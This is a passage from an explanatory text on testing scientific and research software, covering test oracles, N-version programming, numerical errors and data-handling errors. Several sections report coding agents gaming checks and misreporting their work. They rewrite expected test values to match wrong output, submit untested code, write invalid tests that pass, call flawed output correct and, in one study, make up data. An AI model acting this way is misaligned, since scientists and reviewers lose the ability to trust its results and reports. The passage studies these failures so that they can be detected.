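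Their statistical objection is more serious. Coverage and suite size are so closely related that holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. If they moved together perfectly, suites of the same size would all have the same coverage, leaving no variation in coverage to correlate with fault detection. The weaker correlation also doesn't show that size is the real cause. Developers might write tests to raise coverage, which would make their suites both larger and better at finding faults. Holding size fixed would then hide part of the benefit of coverage.

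Gopinath and colleagues reported a result more favourable to coverage at the same 2014 conference, in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared suites across many projects, because a developer usually needs to judge one suite rather than rank many. They found that statement coverage best predicted how well a suite detected mutants, and that adding suite size to their model did not improve it. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that this too could be because size and coverage are closely related, so neither study cleanly separates the two.

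Chen and colleagues compared test suites on 231 real faults from Java projects. They built some suites by adding a test only if it increased coverage, and compared them with random suites of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault, which is good evidence that coverage carries some information beyond the number of tests. The relationship between coverage and fault detection may differ for tests written by language models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found little sign that suite size distorts this relationship, but they found coverage unreliable when the code shown to the model may already contain the bug.

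## Where the expected answers come from, and tests written by the code's own author

A person can work out the expected answer to the trial's four-row test by hand, but larger inputs need another source, such as a formula, an older program or a second program written for the purpose. Coding agents often write the expected answers themselves. Any of these sources can be wrong, and the error is most serious when the code contains the same mistake.

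### Programs whose right output is unknown

Elaine Weyuker described the oracle problem in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if finding the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Her definition covers programs written to find an unknown answer, like the trial analysis, and programs that print more output than anyone can check. She also included cases where the tester misunderstands what the program should do and so compares its output with the wrong answer.

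She thought that people should still test such programs. They can run the programs on simple inputs with known answers, compare them with a second program for the same task (a pseudo-oracle), or at least check that the output is plausible. These are all substitutes for knowing the right answer, and they can fail in two ways. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, in which the tester believes that a wrong program has passed, from a false alarm, in which the tester believes that a correct program has failed. Misses determine the miss rate m, but false alarms also matter because somebody may "repair" code that was right.

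### Formulas, older programs, published numbers and stored output

A closed-form solution is a formula that gives the exact answer directly. These formulas usually exist only for simple cases, which can hide faults. Suppose a tester gives all 100 treated participants a score of 13 and all 100 controls a score of 11. The difference must be 2 and the standard error must be 0. A program would pass even if it used medians instead of means or attached scores to the wrong people within an arm. It would also pass if it divided the variances by the wrong number of participants, because both variances are zero.

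A trusted older program can supply the expected answers for large, realistic inputs. But agreement with it shows only that the two programs give the same answers, and a faithful copy will repeat the older program's mistakes. People may trust the older program because they have used it for years, not because anyone has checked its output.

Published numbers have a similar weakness, since the published analysis may be wrong. OpenAI cites several cases in which errors in software, databases or workflows cast doubt on published conclusions or invalidated them. Rounding can also hide errors. If an article reports the trial's difference as 2.0, a program that loses one treated participant with a score of 15 will still appear to match, because its result of 1.98 rounds to 2.0.

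The easiest source of expected answers is the program's own past output. A programmer runs the code, stores the result, and writes a test that fails if the result ever changes. This catches accidental changes during a rewrite, but it also preserves any existing error. If the trial program lacked its recoding line when somebody stored the output, the expected difference would be 1.54. The test would pass until someone corrected the fault, and then it would fail. An agent that writes tests after finishing the code can easily produce tests of this kind by running the code and copying the numbers into assertions.

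### Programs written separately

A second implementation looks more independent, because a different person can write it without seeing the first. Engineers have used this idea, called N-version programming, in safety-critical systems since the late 1970s. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The cost kept the method rare, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models have made them cheap to produce.

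The method depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

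The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and all the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if all 27 had each failed on 1% of inputs, the chance of eight independent failures coinciding even once in the million tests would have been less than one in 4,000. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes the study's conclusion that the results rule out independence at the 99% confidence level.

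Knight and Leveson had expected something like this. They thought that people who solve a hard problem separately tend to make the same mistakes, for example with boundary cases, and when they asked the programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment was limited to one problem, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot confirm that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. They also found the other arguments for independence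 too weak to justify assuming it.

Research code doesn't need that level of reliability, and agreement between two programs is still evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on why programs go wrong. Suppose that 60% of the programs people write for the trial are correct, 20% include the −9s in the average and return 1.54, and the other 20% are wrong in ways that no other program repeats. If two programs are written independently, there is a 36% chance that both are correct and a 4% chance that both return 1.54. If they agree, the probability that they are right is 36/40, or 90%.

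Now suppose the −9 mistake comes from a gap in the specification, so that either both programs make it or neither does. Both then return 1.54 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, each program is correct with probability 0.75, so both are correct in 45% of all cases (0.8 × 0.75²). If the programs agree, they are right with probability 45/65, or 69%, even though each program on its own is as reliable as before.

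Two language models may share more mistakes than two people do, since their training data overlap and a scientist will usually give them the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues got identical wrong estimates from two companies' models, which is consistent with this, but a single example doesn't show how common shared mistakes are.

### Agents working against an external reference

OpenAI's field report of July 2026 describes eight projects in which groups used coding agents on scientific software, mostly in biology. The groups wrote their accounts after finishing the work. OpenAI standardised the accounts and checked some of the public code, but did not reproduce every benchmark or confirm every result. The projects followed no common protocol, and OpenAI does not present them as a representative sample. OpenAI sells coding agents, and its employees took part in three of the projects.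 The reported successes are therefore claims by the people who did the work. The accounts of what went wrong are probably more reliable, because the groups had little reason to invent failures.

Agents did best when contributors could compare the output with something external, such as an existing program, an existing test suite or, in the case of the immunology tool MHCflurry, the predictions of already released models. In seven of the eight projects, people decided what counted as success, and they did not find the agents' own assessments reliable evidence that the work was complete. The exception was HI.SIM, a DNA sequencing simulator, where the agent built its own checks. It had an unusually strict reference, because the faster program had to produce exactly the same bytes as the original.

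The failures were often easy to miss. In RustQC, which combines fifteen quality-control tools into one program, the agent usually detected small differences between its numbers and those of the original tools, but called them acceptable and declared the task finished. In svb, a library for compressing integers, the agent kept replacing the required method with a simplified, incorrect one, and wrote plausible tests that passed but were not valid. The developer found these errors by reading the code at every step. The developer of kuva, a plotting library, had to inspect more than 900 plots by eye, because the agent would describe a plot as correct when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong.

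The report's clearest example of testing against an older program is rustar-aligner, a Rust rewrite of STAR. STAR is a widely used program that finds where in a genome each fragment of sequenced RNA, called a read, came from. It has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ and no longer has an active maintainer, so a group of developers used agents to rewrite it. The tests used STAR's output for each read as the expected answer.

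The agents stopped making progress at about 90% agreement. Several faults overlapped, so correcting one made other tests fail, and the agents then undid the correction. The developers got past this by letting the agents add debugging output to STAR. The agents could then follow single reads through both programs and find the step where they diverged. One recurring fault was a "greater than or equal to" where STAR has "greater than", which changed the result only occasionally.

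On 10,000 yeast reads, the finished program agreed with STAR on 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired reads. A read counted as agreeing if both programs gave it the same position and the same values in four other fields. The developers adjusted for ties, where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions.

The disagreements come to roughly 20 reads in 10,000, and how much they matter depends on whether they are scattered or concentrated in a few genes. A small yeast sample may lack situations that are common in human data. The comparison also covered only some of the output, and the developers found more faults when they ran the program inside a standard analysis pipeline. The program miscounted unmapped reads, added 33 to the quality scores (which doubled the reported average), and dropped fields that another program needed to estimate gene expression. Even complete agreement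 with STAR would not show that STAR places reads correctly.

### When the check or the reference is wrong

HelixForge, built by the company MinosAI, inserts known mutations into real DNA sequencing data. Scientists use data modified this way to test programs that detect mutations, because they know which mutations the programs should find. If the tool inserts mutations incorrectly, scientists who use its data will have the wrong expected answers for their tests.

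The standard tool for this job is BamSurgeon, which researchers had relied on for a decade. MinosAI began by using agents to examine and improve it, and found defects. For example, BamSurgeon left outdated tags in the data and overwrote the labels that group reads together. It also recalculates the position of every read it edits, which leaves a recognisable pattern around each inserted mutation. In a comparison on one stretch of ten million DNA bases, MinosAI counted about 1,971 edited reads with this pattern per BamSurgeon run and 0.4 per HelixForge run. If MinosAI had required HelixForge to match BamSurgeon's output exactly, HelixForge would have had to reproduce the pattern too.

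MinosAI instead compared both tools' results with the frequency it had requested for each mutation, which it knew independently of the tools. The average error was 0.076 for BamSurgeon and 0.034 for HelixForge. MinosAI ran this comparison itself, on a single donor's genome, and has not published its source code.

The same project also had a false alarm. DNA has two strands, and reads that contain a mutation should come from both in roughly equal numbers. An early check reported an imbalance, and the agents began changing the HelixForge code to correct it. The code was correct, but the check used only a subset of the reads, and a small subset can easily look unbalanced by chance. With ten reads, for instance, a split of 8 to 2 or worse occurs about 11% of the time.

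False alarms are a particular risk with agents, because an agent told to make the tests pass will often respond to a failure by changing the code. Suppose someone adds a check of the standard error to the trial's four-row test, but calculates each arm's variance by dividing by the number of scores instead of by one less than that number. The expected value is then 1.0 instead of the correct 1.41. An agent could make the test pass by replacing the correct formula in the code with the wrong one. On the real data, the standard error would then be only about 0.5% too small, and nobody would notice.

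### Agents that write their own tests

In the OpenAI projects, people supplied or reviewed most of the checks. When nobody does, the agent writes both the code and its tests. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune studied this on 17 finite element tasks, ranging from generating a mesh to computing how a solid vibrates. Each task came with a detailed description of the required function. They tested 15 models, with five trials per task, and measured code writing and test writing separately.

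A program succeeded if its outputs matched those of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs. A test succeeded only if the reference program passed it and every program in a set of deliberately faulty ones failed it. The models could not run any code in this part of the study.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
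| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing programs, but only about half of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra was the best at writing tests. The rankings clearly differ, but a model's 82.6% for tests isn't directly comparable with its 82.4% for programs, because the two percentages measure different things. On two versions of a task about how thin plates bend, Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all ten trials but no successful tests. On another task, which asked for a set of formulas called Specht shape functions, Astra never wrote a correct program, but all of its tests succeeded.

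Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code before submitting it, in two settings. In SimpleAgent, a model could only run Python and submit. OpenHands added file editing, a terminal and web access. On average, the six models produced a correct program in 59% of trials without running code, 70% with SimpleAgent and 63% with OpenHands. In many OpenHands trials, the model ran out of budget before submitting anything.

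Some of the improvement was in consistency. Hamdi and colleagues used five trials of each task to estimate the chance that three attempts would all succeed. They calculated this as the share of possible groups of three trials in which all three succeeded. Five successes give 100%, four give 40%, three give 10%, and two or fewer give 0%. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of three successes. The first figure is useful to someone who has several programs and an oracle to identify the correct one, but a scientist who asks an agent for one analysis has no others to choose from.

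Across both settings, the agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. The agents had done some checking of their own in all 249 cases. The study sorts the reasons this checking failed into six categories, and a case can belong to more than one.

| Why the agent's checks failed | Wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a cube with sides of length 1. It failed on a distorted shape. |
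| The checks were too general | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 checked a symmetry that the equations must have and how the solid moves when nothing deforms it. Its program also failed on a distorted shape. |
| The code and the expected answer shared an error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the program and the tests. |
| The agent changed the test to fit the output | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong result. |
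| The agent changed the code after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests had passed and submitted it untested. It gave negative values for a quantity that cannot be negative. |
| The assertions were too weak | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

The first two categories overlap in 137 cases, and at least one of them applies to 220 of the 249. In the trial, a suite with both weaknesses might use only complete tables and require only that the standard error be positive. Better inputs and exact expected values would fix both weaknesses. Someone reading the tests can often see that these inputs and values are missing.

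Shared errors are harder to deal with, because additional tests by the same agent may contain the same error. An agent that mistakes −9 for a real score could write a test that includes a −9, average it into the expected answer, and see the test pass. The test would even count as covering one of the data conditions on the list for a thorough suite. Stronger models did not clearly avoid the problem. Claude Opus 5 had the fewest wrong submissions of the six models, 19, but 7 of them involved a shared error.

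When an agent changes a test to fit the code's output, that output becomes the expected answer, as in a test built from stored output, but here the agent has already seen evidence of the fault. A scientist who sees only the final tests cannot tell that this happened. Of the 15 cases of untested changes, 14 came from SimpleAgent, which accepts a submission whenever the latest run ended without an error.

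The percentages describe only failures, because Hamdi and colleagues did not classify the checks behind the 677 correct submissions. Many of the agents that wrote them may also have tested only a simple cube, so the 73.1% doesn't show how much narrow testing raises the chance of a wrong program. The researchers developed the categories by reading more than 20 failed runs and comparing trial judgements, but three language models then labelled all 249. The three gave identical sets of labels in only 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the other 145. The three models' agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 for weak assertions to 0.88 for untested changes.

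### Separate coder and tester agents

The researchers also tried dividing the work between two agents. The coder writes the program and can run it up to three times before passing each version to the tester. The tester works from the task description and can run the program, but cannot read its source code or the coder's conversation. It keeps its tests from one version to the next and sends the coder written comments with the names of the tests that failed. Only the tester can submit. The coder therefore cannot change a test to fit its output, or change the code after the last check.

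In one run, Fable 5.1 wrote code to compute how a rubber-like material deforms, and Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched a closed-form solution for uniform stretching to within about 10⁻¹¹, which would have convinced many people. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved the object's whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but a point inside ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and corrected it. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then and the study's independent evaluation.

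When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, the chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%, the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, it was 84.7%. Astra had scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4% when each wrote code once without running it.

This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the roles. The researchers never tested Fable or Astra working alone with the ability to run and revise code, which by itself improved most of the models that had it. A pair of agents may also use more computation than a single agent. Each trial had the same limit, but the researchers did not match the amount actually used, and they recommend a comparison that does. They describe the experiment as exploratory.

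The two pairs still submitted 16 wrong programs in 170 trials, and the tester had approved all of them. Fifteen came from two tasks, the Specht shape functions and a version of the thin-plate task in which the coder had to write those functions. When the researchers supplied the functions, both pairs solved the plate task in all five trials. So the errors clustered on one difficult piece of mathematics, and a separate tester with the same task description usually failed to catch them. The errors of Knight and Leveson's programmers similarly clustered on certain inputs.

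## Numerical errors that leave plausible output

A program can implement the right formula and still return a wrong number. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, and simulations replace continuous change with small steps. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they can grow large without causing a crash or a warning. They may matter more as coding agents improve. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), a study of AI-written quantum solvers, found that weaker models mostly produced invalid code or misused libraries, while stronger models tended to fail because their results were numerically inaccurate.

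### Rounding and the order of addition

Most scientific programs store numbers in double precision, a format with about 16 significant digits. Each addition rounds its result to that precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A correct program that splits a sum among several processors may therefore return slightly different totals on different machines.

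Rounding errors become serious when a program adds small numbers to a much larger running total. Single precision, which many programs use to save memory or time, keeps only about 7 significant digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so a loop that counts 20 million records by adding 1 for each gives a total that is 16% too low. The total still looks plausible, and a test with 1,000 records passes because single precision holds totals that small exactly.

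Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pair totals in pairs, and so on, avoids most of the problem. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of values, whereas with a running total it grows in proportion to that number.

### Subtracting nearly equal numbers

When a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the digits they share disappear and the rounding errors remain. Numerical analysts call this cancellation. It can ruin a common formula for the sample variance:

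s² = (Σx² − (Σx)²/n) / (n − 1)

Programmers like this formula because it needs only one pass through the data. For the values 4, 7, 13 and 16, the sum of squares is 490 and the square of the sum, divided by 4, is 400. The difference is 90, and dividing by 3 gives the correct variance, 30.

Adding 10⁹ to each value doesn't change their spread, so the variance is still 30. But the two quantities in the formula are now 4,000,000,080,000,000,490 and 4,000,000,080,000,000,400. Double-precision numbers of this size are 512 apart, so the computer cannot store either one exactly. After rounding at each step, the first ends in 000 and the second in 512. The difference is −512 instead of 90, and the program returns a variance of −170.67.

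A negative variance is impossible, so someone may notice it. Adding 10⁸ instead gives 29.33, which looks reasonable. A test on the original four numbers passes in both cases. Real data can have offsets this large. For example, times stored as seconds since 1970 are now about 1.8 billion, and a scientist may want the variance of event times that are only a few seconds apart.

Computing the mean first and then adding up the squared differences from it avoids the error and gives 30 for all three sets of numbers. The variance function in the trial program works this way, but an agent that rewrote the program to read a huge file only once might switch to the one-pass formula.

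### Unfinished solvers and coarse steps

Many programs solve equations by improving a guess repeatedly until it hardly changes, but the guess can still be far from the right answer at that point. Suppose the right answer is 10, the first guess is 0, and each step closes 1% of the remaining gap. A solver that stops when two successive guesses differ by less than 0.001 returns about 9.90, so its error is roughly 100 times the stopping threshold. If the program also limits the solver to 100 steps, the solver returns 6.34. Solvers often set a separate status value when they run out of steps, but the rest of the program can ignore it. A test can miss these errors if it uses an easier problem. If each step closes 90% of the gap, the solver's answer is within about 0.0001 of the truth and the test passes.

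Simulations of change over time have a similar weakness. Suppose a patient has 1 mg of a drug in the blood and loses it at an hourly rate equal to the amount present. At each time step, a simple program multiplies the current amount by the length of the step and subtracts the result. The exact amount after one hour is 0.368 mg.

| Time step (hours) | Computed amount after one hour (mg) | Error |
|---|---|---|
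| 0.5 | 0.250 | −32% |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | −5% |
| 0.01 | 0.366 | −0.5% |

All three runs show the drug level falling towards zero, as it should. A test in which a drip adds 2 mg an hour and the patient loses none would pass with any step size, because this method is exact when the rate is constant. Repeating the original calculation with a smaller step would reveal the error, and measuring how quickly the error shrinks as the step gets smaller is a stronger check.

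*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from molecular dynamics, which computes the motion of atoms. The user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). If the agent uses 1, the results remain valid. If it uses 10, the simulation crashes, which makes the error obvious. If it uses 3, the simulation finishes normally but gets the thermodynamics wrong.

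A spatial grid that is too coarse also smooths away sharp changes while leaving output that looks clean. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes how a newcomer to multiphysics simulation has to choose equations, a grid scheme, solver settings and boundary conditions all at once. Any of these choices can produce a run that finishes without error but represents the wrong physics, and someone without the expertise to choose well may also be unable to see the mistake in the output.

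### Wrong units, constants and seeds

A program can also do accurate arithmetic on the wrong numbers. Python's cosine function expects angles in radians. A program that passes it 50 degrees without converting gets 0.965 instead of 0.643. Both values lie between −1 and 1, so a range check passes. A test with an angle of zero also passes, because the cosine of zero is 1 in either unit.

*Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem with two equal resistors in series across a 5-volt supply. The voltage between the resistors should be 2.50 V. When the researchers left the far end of the second resistor unconnected, a standard circuit simulator reported 5.00 V without a warning. That is the right answer for the circuit as described, and 5 V is an ordinary voltage with that supply.

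Random numbers can cause errors when a program divides its work among several processes. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, the seed. Suppose the trial's statistician simulates 10,000 trials in ten processes to estimate the chance of detecting a two-point difference. If every process starts from the same seed, all ten simulate the same 1,000 trials. The program might report a chance of 80% with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, when the true standard error is 1.3. The 80% estimate is unbiased, so nothing looks wrong. Tests typically use one process and a fixed seed to make the output repeatable, so the duplication never occurs in them.

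### Choosing a tolerance

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect unit conversions and flawed formulas among the plausible-looking mistakes in AI-written scientific code. It recommends comparing simulations with known solutions, because a program either reproduces the solution within a specified tolerance or does not. Someone has to choose that tolerance, which is the largest difference that still counts as a pass.

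The trial's test can require exactly 2.0 because the scores are small whole numbers with exact averages. With decimal fractions, a correct program's result may differ from the expected answer in the sixteenth digit, so a test that allows no difference may fail when the program runs on another processor.

A test with a loose tolerance can pass a useless program. By default, the `isclose` function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, allows a difference of 10⁻⁸ plus 10⁻⁵ times the expected value. If the expected answer is a movement of 5 nanometres, written in metres as 5 × 10⁻⁹, an output of zero passes.

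A good tolerance is larger than the known error of the method and smaller than any error that would matter. In the drug example, the expected result is 0.368 mg and the error with a step of 0.01 hours is about 0.002 mg. With a tolerance of 0.001 mg, the test would reject the correct program. With a tolerance of 0.004 mg, about 1% of the expected result, the test would accept the correct program but reject one that mistakenly uses a step of 0.1 hours, which gives an error of 0.019 mg. It would also reject an output of zero.

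The test data affects how tight the tolerance must be. Suppose the trial program counted participants with missing scores when computing the standard error. On the real data, the standard error would be only 1% too small, so a test with a 5% tolerance would miss the fault. In the seven-participant test, where two scores are missing, the same fault gives 1.29 instead of 1.53, an error of 15%, which a test with a 1% tolerance would catch.

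When a test compares two versions of the same method, both should have the same method error, so the tolerance needs to allow only for rounding. *Validating LLM-Modernized Scientific Software Through Differential Fault Injection* (2026) adds the same artificial errors to a program and to its AI-written replacement, then compares the two. It treats a relative error of 2⁻⁵² (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶) as close to double-precision rounding, and 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) as typical of single precision. A test with a relative tolerance between these, such as 10⁻¹⁰, would usually pass after a change of processor and fail after an accidental switch to single precision. Some calculations magnify rounding errors, though, so it helps to measure the differences between a few machines before choosing a tolerance.

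MHCflurry, a project in OpenAI's field report, predicts which protein fragments a cell will display to the immune system. In early 2026 its developers had two coding agents move it from one neural-network library, TensorFlow, to another, PyTorch. The new version could load the old trained models unchanged, so any difference in predictions had to come from the code or the libraries. The developers compared predictions for 315 combinations of protein fragments and immune-system gene variants, and set tolerances that required both the absolute and relative differences to be small. Using both helps because a relative limit can be too strict for values near zero, while an absolute limit can be too loose for small ones.

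Some of the differences the developers had to track down came from default settings, such as how each library pads the edges of its input. Others came from mistakes the agents made while copying the network designs, or from numerical differences between the libraries' versions of the same operation. A tolerance wide enough to ignore all of these differences would also have hidden the agents' mistakes. Every predicted quantity eventually agreed within what the developers call a very small tolerance, although they give no figure.

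### Nine seismic packages

Scientists had evidence of large numerical disagreements between scientific programs long before AI wrote code. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) gave the same data and settings to nine commercial packages for processing seismic recordings, which geologists use to look for oil and gas. Different companies had independently written the packages in Fortran, from the same or similar published algorithms. The average difference between the results grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

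In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) reports that the packages agreed to within about 0.001% after reading in the data, roughly the limit of single precision. By the end of processing they agreed to only about one significant figure, while geologists relied on two or three. The nine final images of the rock differed but looked equally legitimate, and Hatton warned that such differences could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

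Some of the nine packages had shifted the data by one or two positions, a typical programming slip. Several times, the researchers reported a discrepancy to a package's developers. Each time the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. Rounding was not the main cause of the discrepancies. When an earlier study ran a single seismic package on different machines and compilers, the results still agreed to four figures. All the companies had written testing policies, some of them exceptionally thorough.

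The experiment measured disagreement, so it does not show how far any one package was from the truth. It also covered a single industry, more than thirty years ago. The problem has also appeared more recently. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) describes a 2019 comparison of five programs that process sonar echoes from the sea floor. Maps that different packages make from the same data often differ by more than 5 decibels, or a factor of about three in intensity. The researchers traced some of the differences to scientific assumptions and others to how the programs did their calculations.

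### A checking agent for simulations

Coding agents often fail to investigate suspicious output. In *PRBench* (2026), where agents tried to reproduce physics papers, they almost never worked back from an anomaly to its cause. In one task, Codex wrote scripts that ran without error but produced zero output. Agents typically accepted such results as valid, and in the worst cases made up data.

In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) assigns checking to a separate agent. One agent turns a written problem into a specification with equations, boundary conditions and a tolerance. Before any code runs, the checking agent applies five checks, including whether the units are consistent, whether the problem has a unique, stable solution, and whether the time step is small enough. After another agent writes and runs the solver, the checking agent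 audits the output for problems such as violations of conservation laws or physically impossible values.

Yang counted a silent failure when a result looked correct but missed the required tolerance when compared with an expert's solution.

| Checks used | Silent failures in 134 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 56 (42%) |
| Before the run only | 8 (6%) |
| Before and after the run | 2 (1.5%) |

The 134 cases are not a representative sample of simulations. Yang used 12 of them to design the checks and built another 50 to cause trouble. The remaining 72 are more informative, because 12 outside scientists submitted them from their own research. The success rate on these rose from 53% to 89%. Of the eight unsuccessful tasks, the checking agent rejected five, two ran out of memory, and only one returned a wrong answer.

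Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system, and acknowledges this in the paper as a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator collected the 72 tasks before the system ran any of them, and the scientists who submitted them evaluated the results. But the only outside replication covered the 12 problems used to design the checks. Without the checking agent, the system failed on 5 of those 12 problems and about 34 of the scientists' tasks, which leaves about 17 failures among the 50 difficult inputs. Oddly, the inputs designed to cause failures therefore caused them less often (34%) than ordinary research problems did (47%).

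The two remaining silent failures both involved systems with more than one possible solution. One was a structure that buckles under a load. The equations also have a solution in which it stays straight, so a program can satisfy them and still give the wrong answer.

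## Data-handling errors that leave plausible output

Before it calculates any statistics, a data analysis program has to read the files, clean the values, join tables, select the relevant rows and keep everything in the right order. A mistake at any of these steps passes wrong numbers to a correct calculation, which then returns an ordinary-looking result.

### Errors at each step

A program that reads a text file has to guess whether each column holds numbers, dates or text. The table library pandas, which the trial program uses, also guesses which entries mean "missing", and "NA" is one of them. Suppose one of the trial's clinics has the code NA, for North Abbey:

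```python
people = pd.read_csv("people.csv")       # the code "NA" becomes a missing value
people.groupby("clinic")["id"].count()   # the clinic vanishes from the counts
```

Excel similarly turns the gene name SEPT2 into the date 2 September. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) found such errors in about a fifth of genomics papers that came with Excel gene lists. Abeysooriya and colleagues repeated the count in 2021 and found them in about 31% of papers from 2014 to 2020. The committee that approves human gene names eventually renamed the affected genes, so SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2.

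Cleaning errors often occur when a program treats special codes, such as the trial's −9, as real numbers. The same code can also mean different things in different columns. For example, −9 is a valid temperature in degrees Celsius but not a valid age.

Joining tables can lose or multiply rows. An inner join drops a participant whose id has a stray space in one table, and it returns several rows for a participant whose id appears several times. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It joined them without specifying which rows to match, so each row in one ranking was paired with every row in the other, which produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another task, an inner join silently dropped a whole year of data.

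An error in reading a file can also cause an error in a later join. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives the example of space-weather files with no header row. The usual pandas command takes the first row of measurements as column names. In a trial run on 100 rows, joining on those columns made the table grow 260-fold without an error message.

Selection errors put the wrong rows in the analysis, often because of a boundary:

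```python
end = pd.Timestamp("2026-03-31")
visits = visits[visits["time"] <= end]   # drops visits later on 31 March
```

Here pandas interprets the date as midnight at the start of 31 March, so the program loses nearly a full day of visits. A program can also apply a boundary correctly but to the wrong column. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) mentions an analysis that selects patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis.

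Some programs select data by weighting it. An analysis of river basins, for example, should count each map cell only in proportion to the land it contains. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from another group's evaluation in which an agent left this weighting out. The resulting figure looked fine and was within a few per cent of the correct values.

Alignment errors attach correct values to the wrong rows or labels. In this version of the trial program, pandas adds the scores by position instead of by id:

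```python
people = people.sort_values("clinic")
people["score"] = scores["score"].to_numpy()
```

If the sorting mixes the two arms thoroughly, both arms will average about 12 and the treatment will appear to do nothing. If it moves only a few people, the difference will hardly change.

Human programmers have made serious errors of this kind. In 2006 the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang and his colleagues retracted five papers because an in-house program had swapped two columns of data, which inverted the maps they used to build their protein structures. They discovered the error after another group published a conflicting structure for a similar protein.

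In 2019 Bhandari Neupane and colleagues found a fault in widely used scripts that predict how molecules respond in a magnetic field. Chemists use these predictions to identify compounds. The scripts depended on the computer listing files in a particular order. Some operating systems listed them in a different order, so the same files gave slightly different predictions on different machines.

AI reviewers can find some data-alignment errors that people miss. Loading a time series in reverse chronological order turns a rising trend into a falling one. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that an AI agent reviewing time-series analyses caught this error, which human reviewers had not raised.

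### Missing codes and duplicate rows in the trial

Without its recoding line, the trial program reports a difference of 1.54 instead of 2.0 because the −9s lower the treated mean more than the control mean. The 100 treated scores add up to 97 × 13 − 3 × 9 = 1,234, which gives a mean of 12.34. The 100 control scores add up to 99 × 11 − 9 = 1,080, which gives a mean of 10.80.

If the real scores in each arm have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error also rises, from 0.43 to 0.60. The reported difference is still about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so most researchers would call it statistically significant. They would conclude that the treatment works, but underestimate its effect by 23%.

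The size of the error depends on how many scores are missing from each arm. Each missing treated score lowers the difference by 0.22, and each missing control score raises it by 0.20. Suppose the observed averages stayed the same. With three scores missing in each arm, the program would report 1.94, which is nearly right. With ten treated scores and one control score missing, it would report exactly zero.

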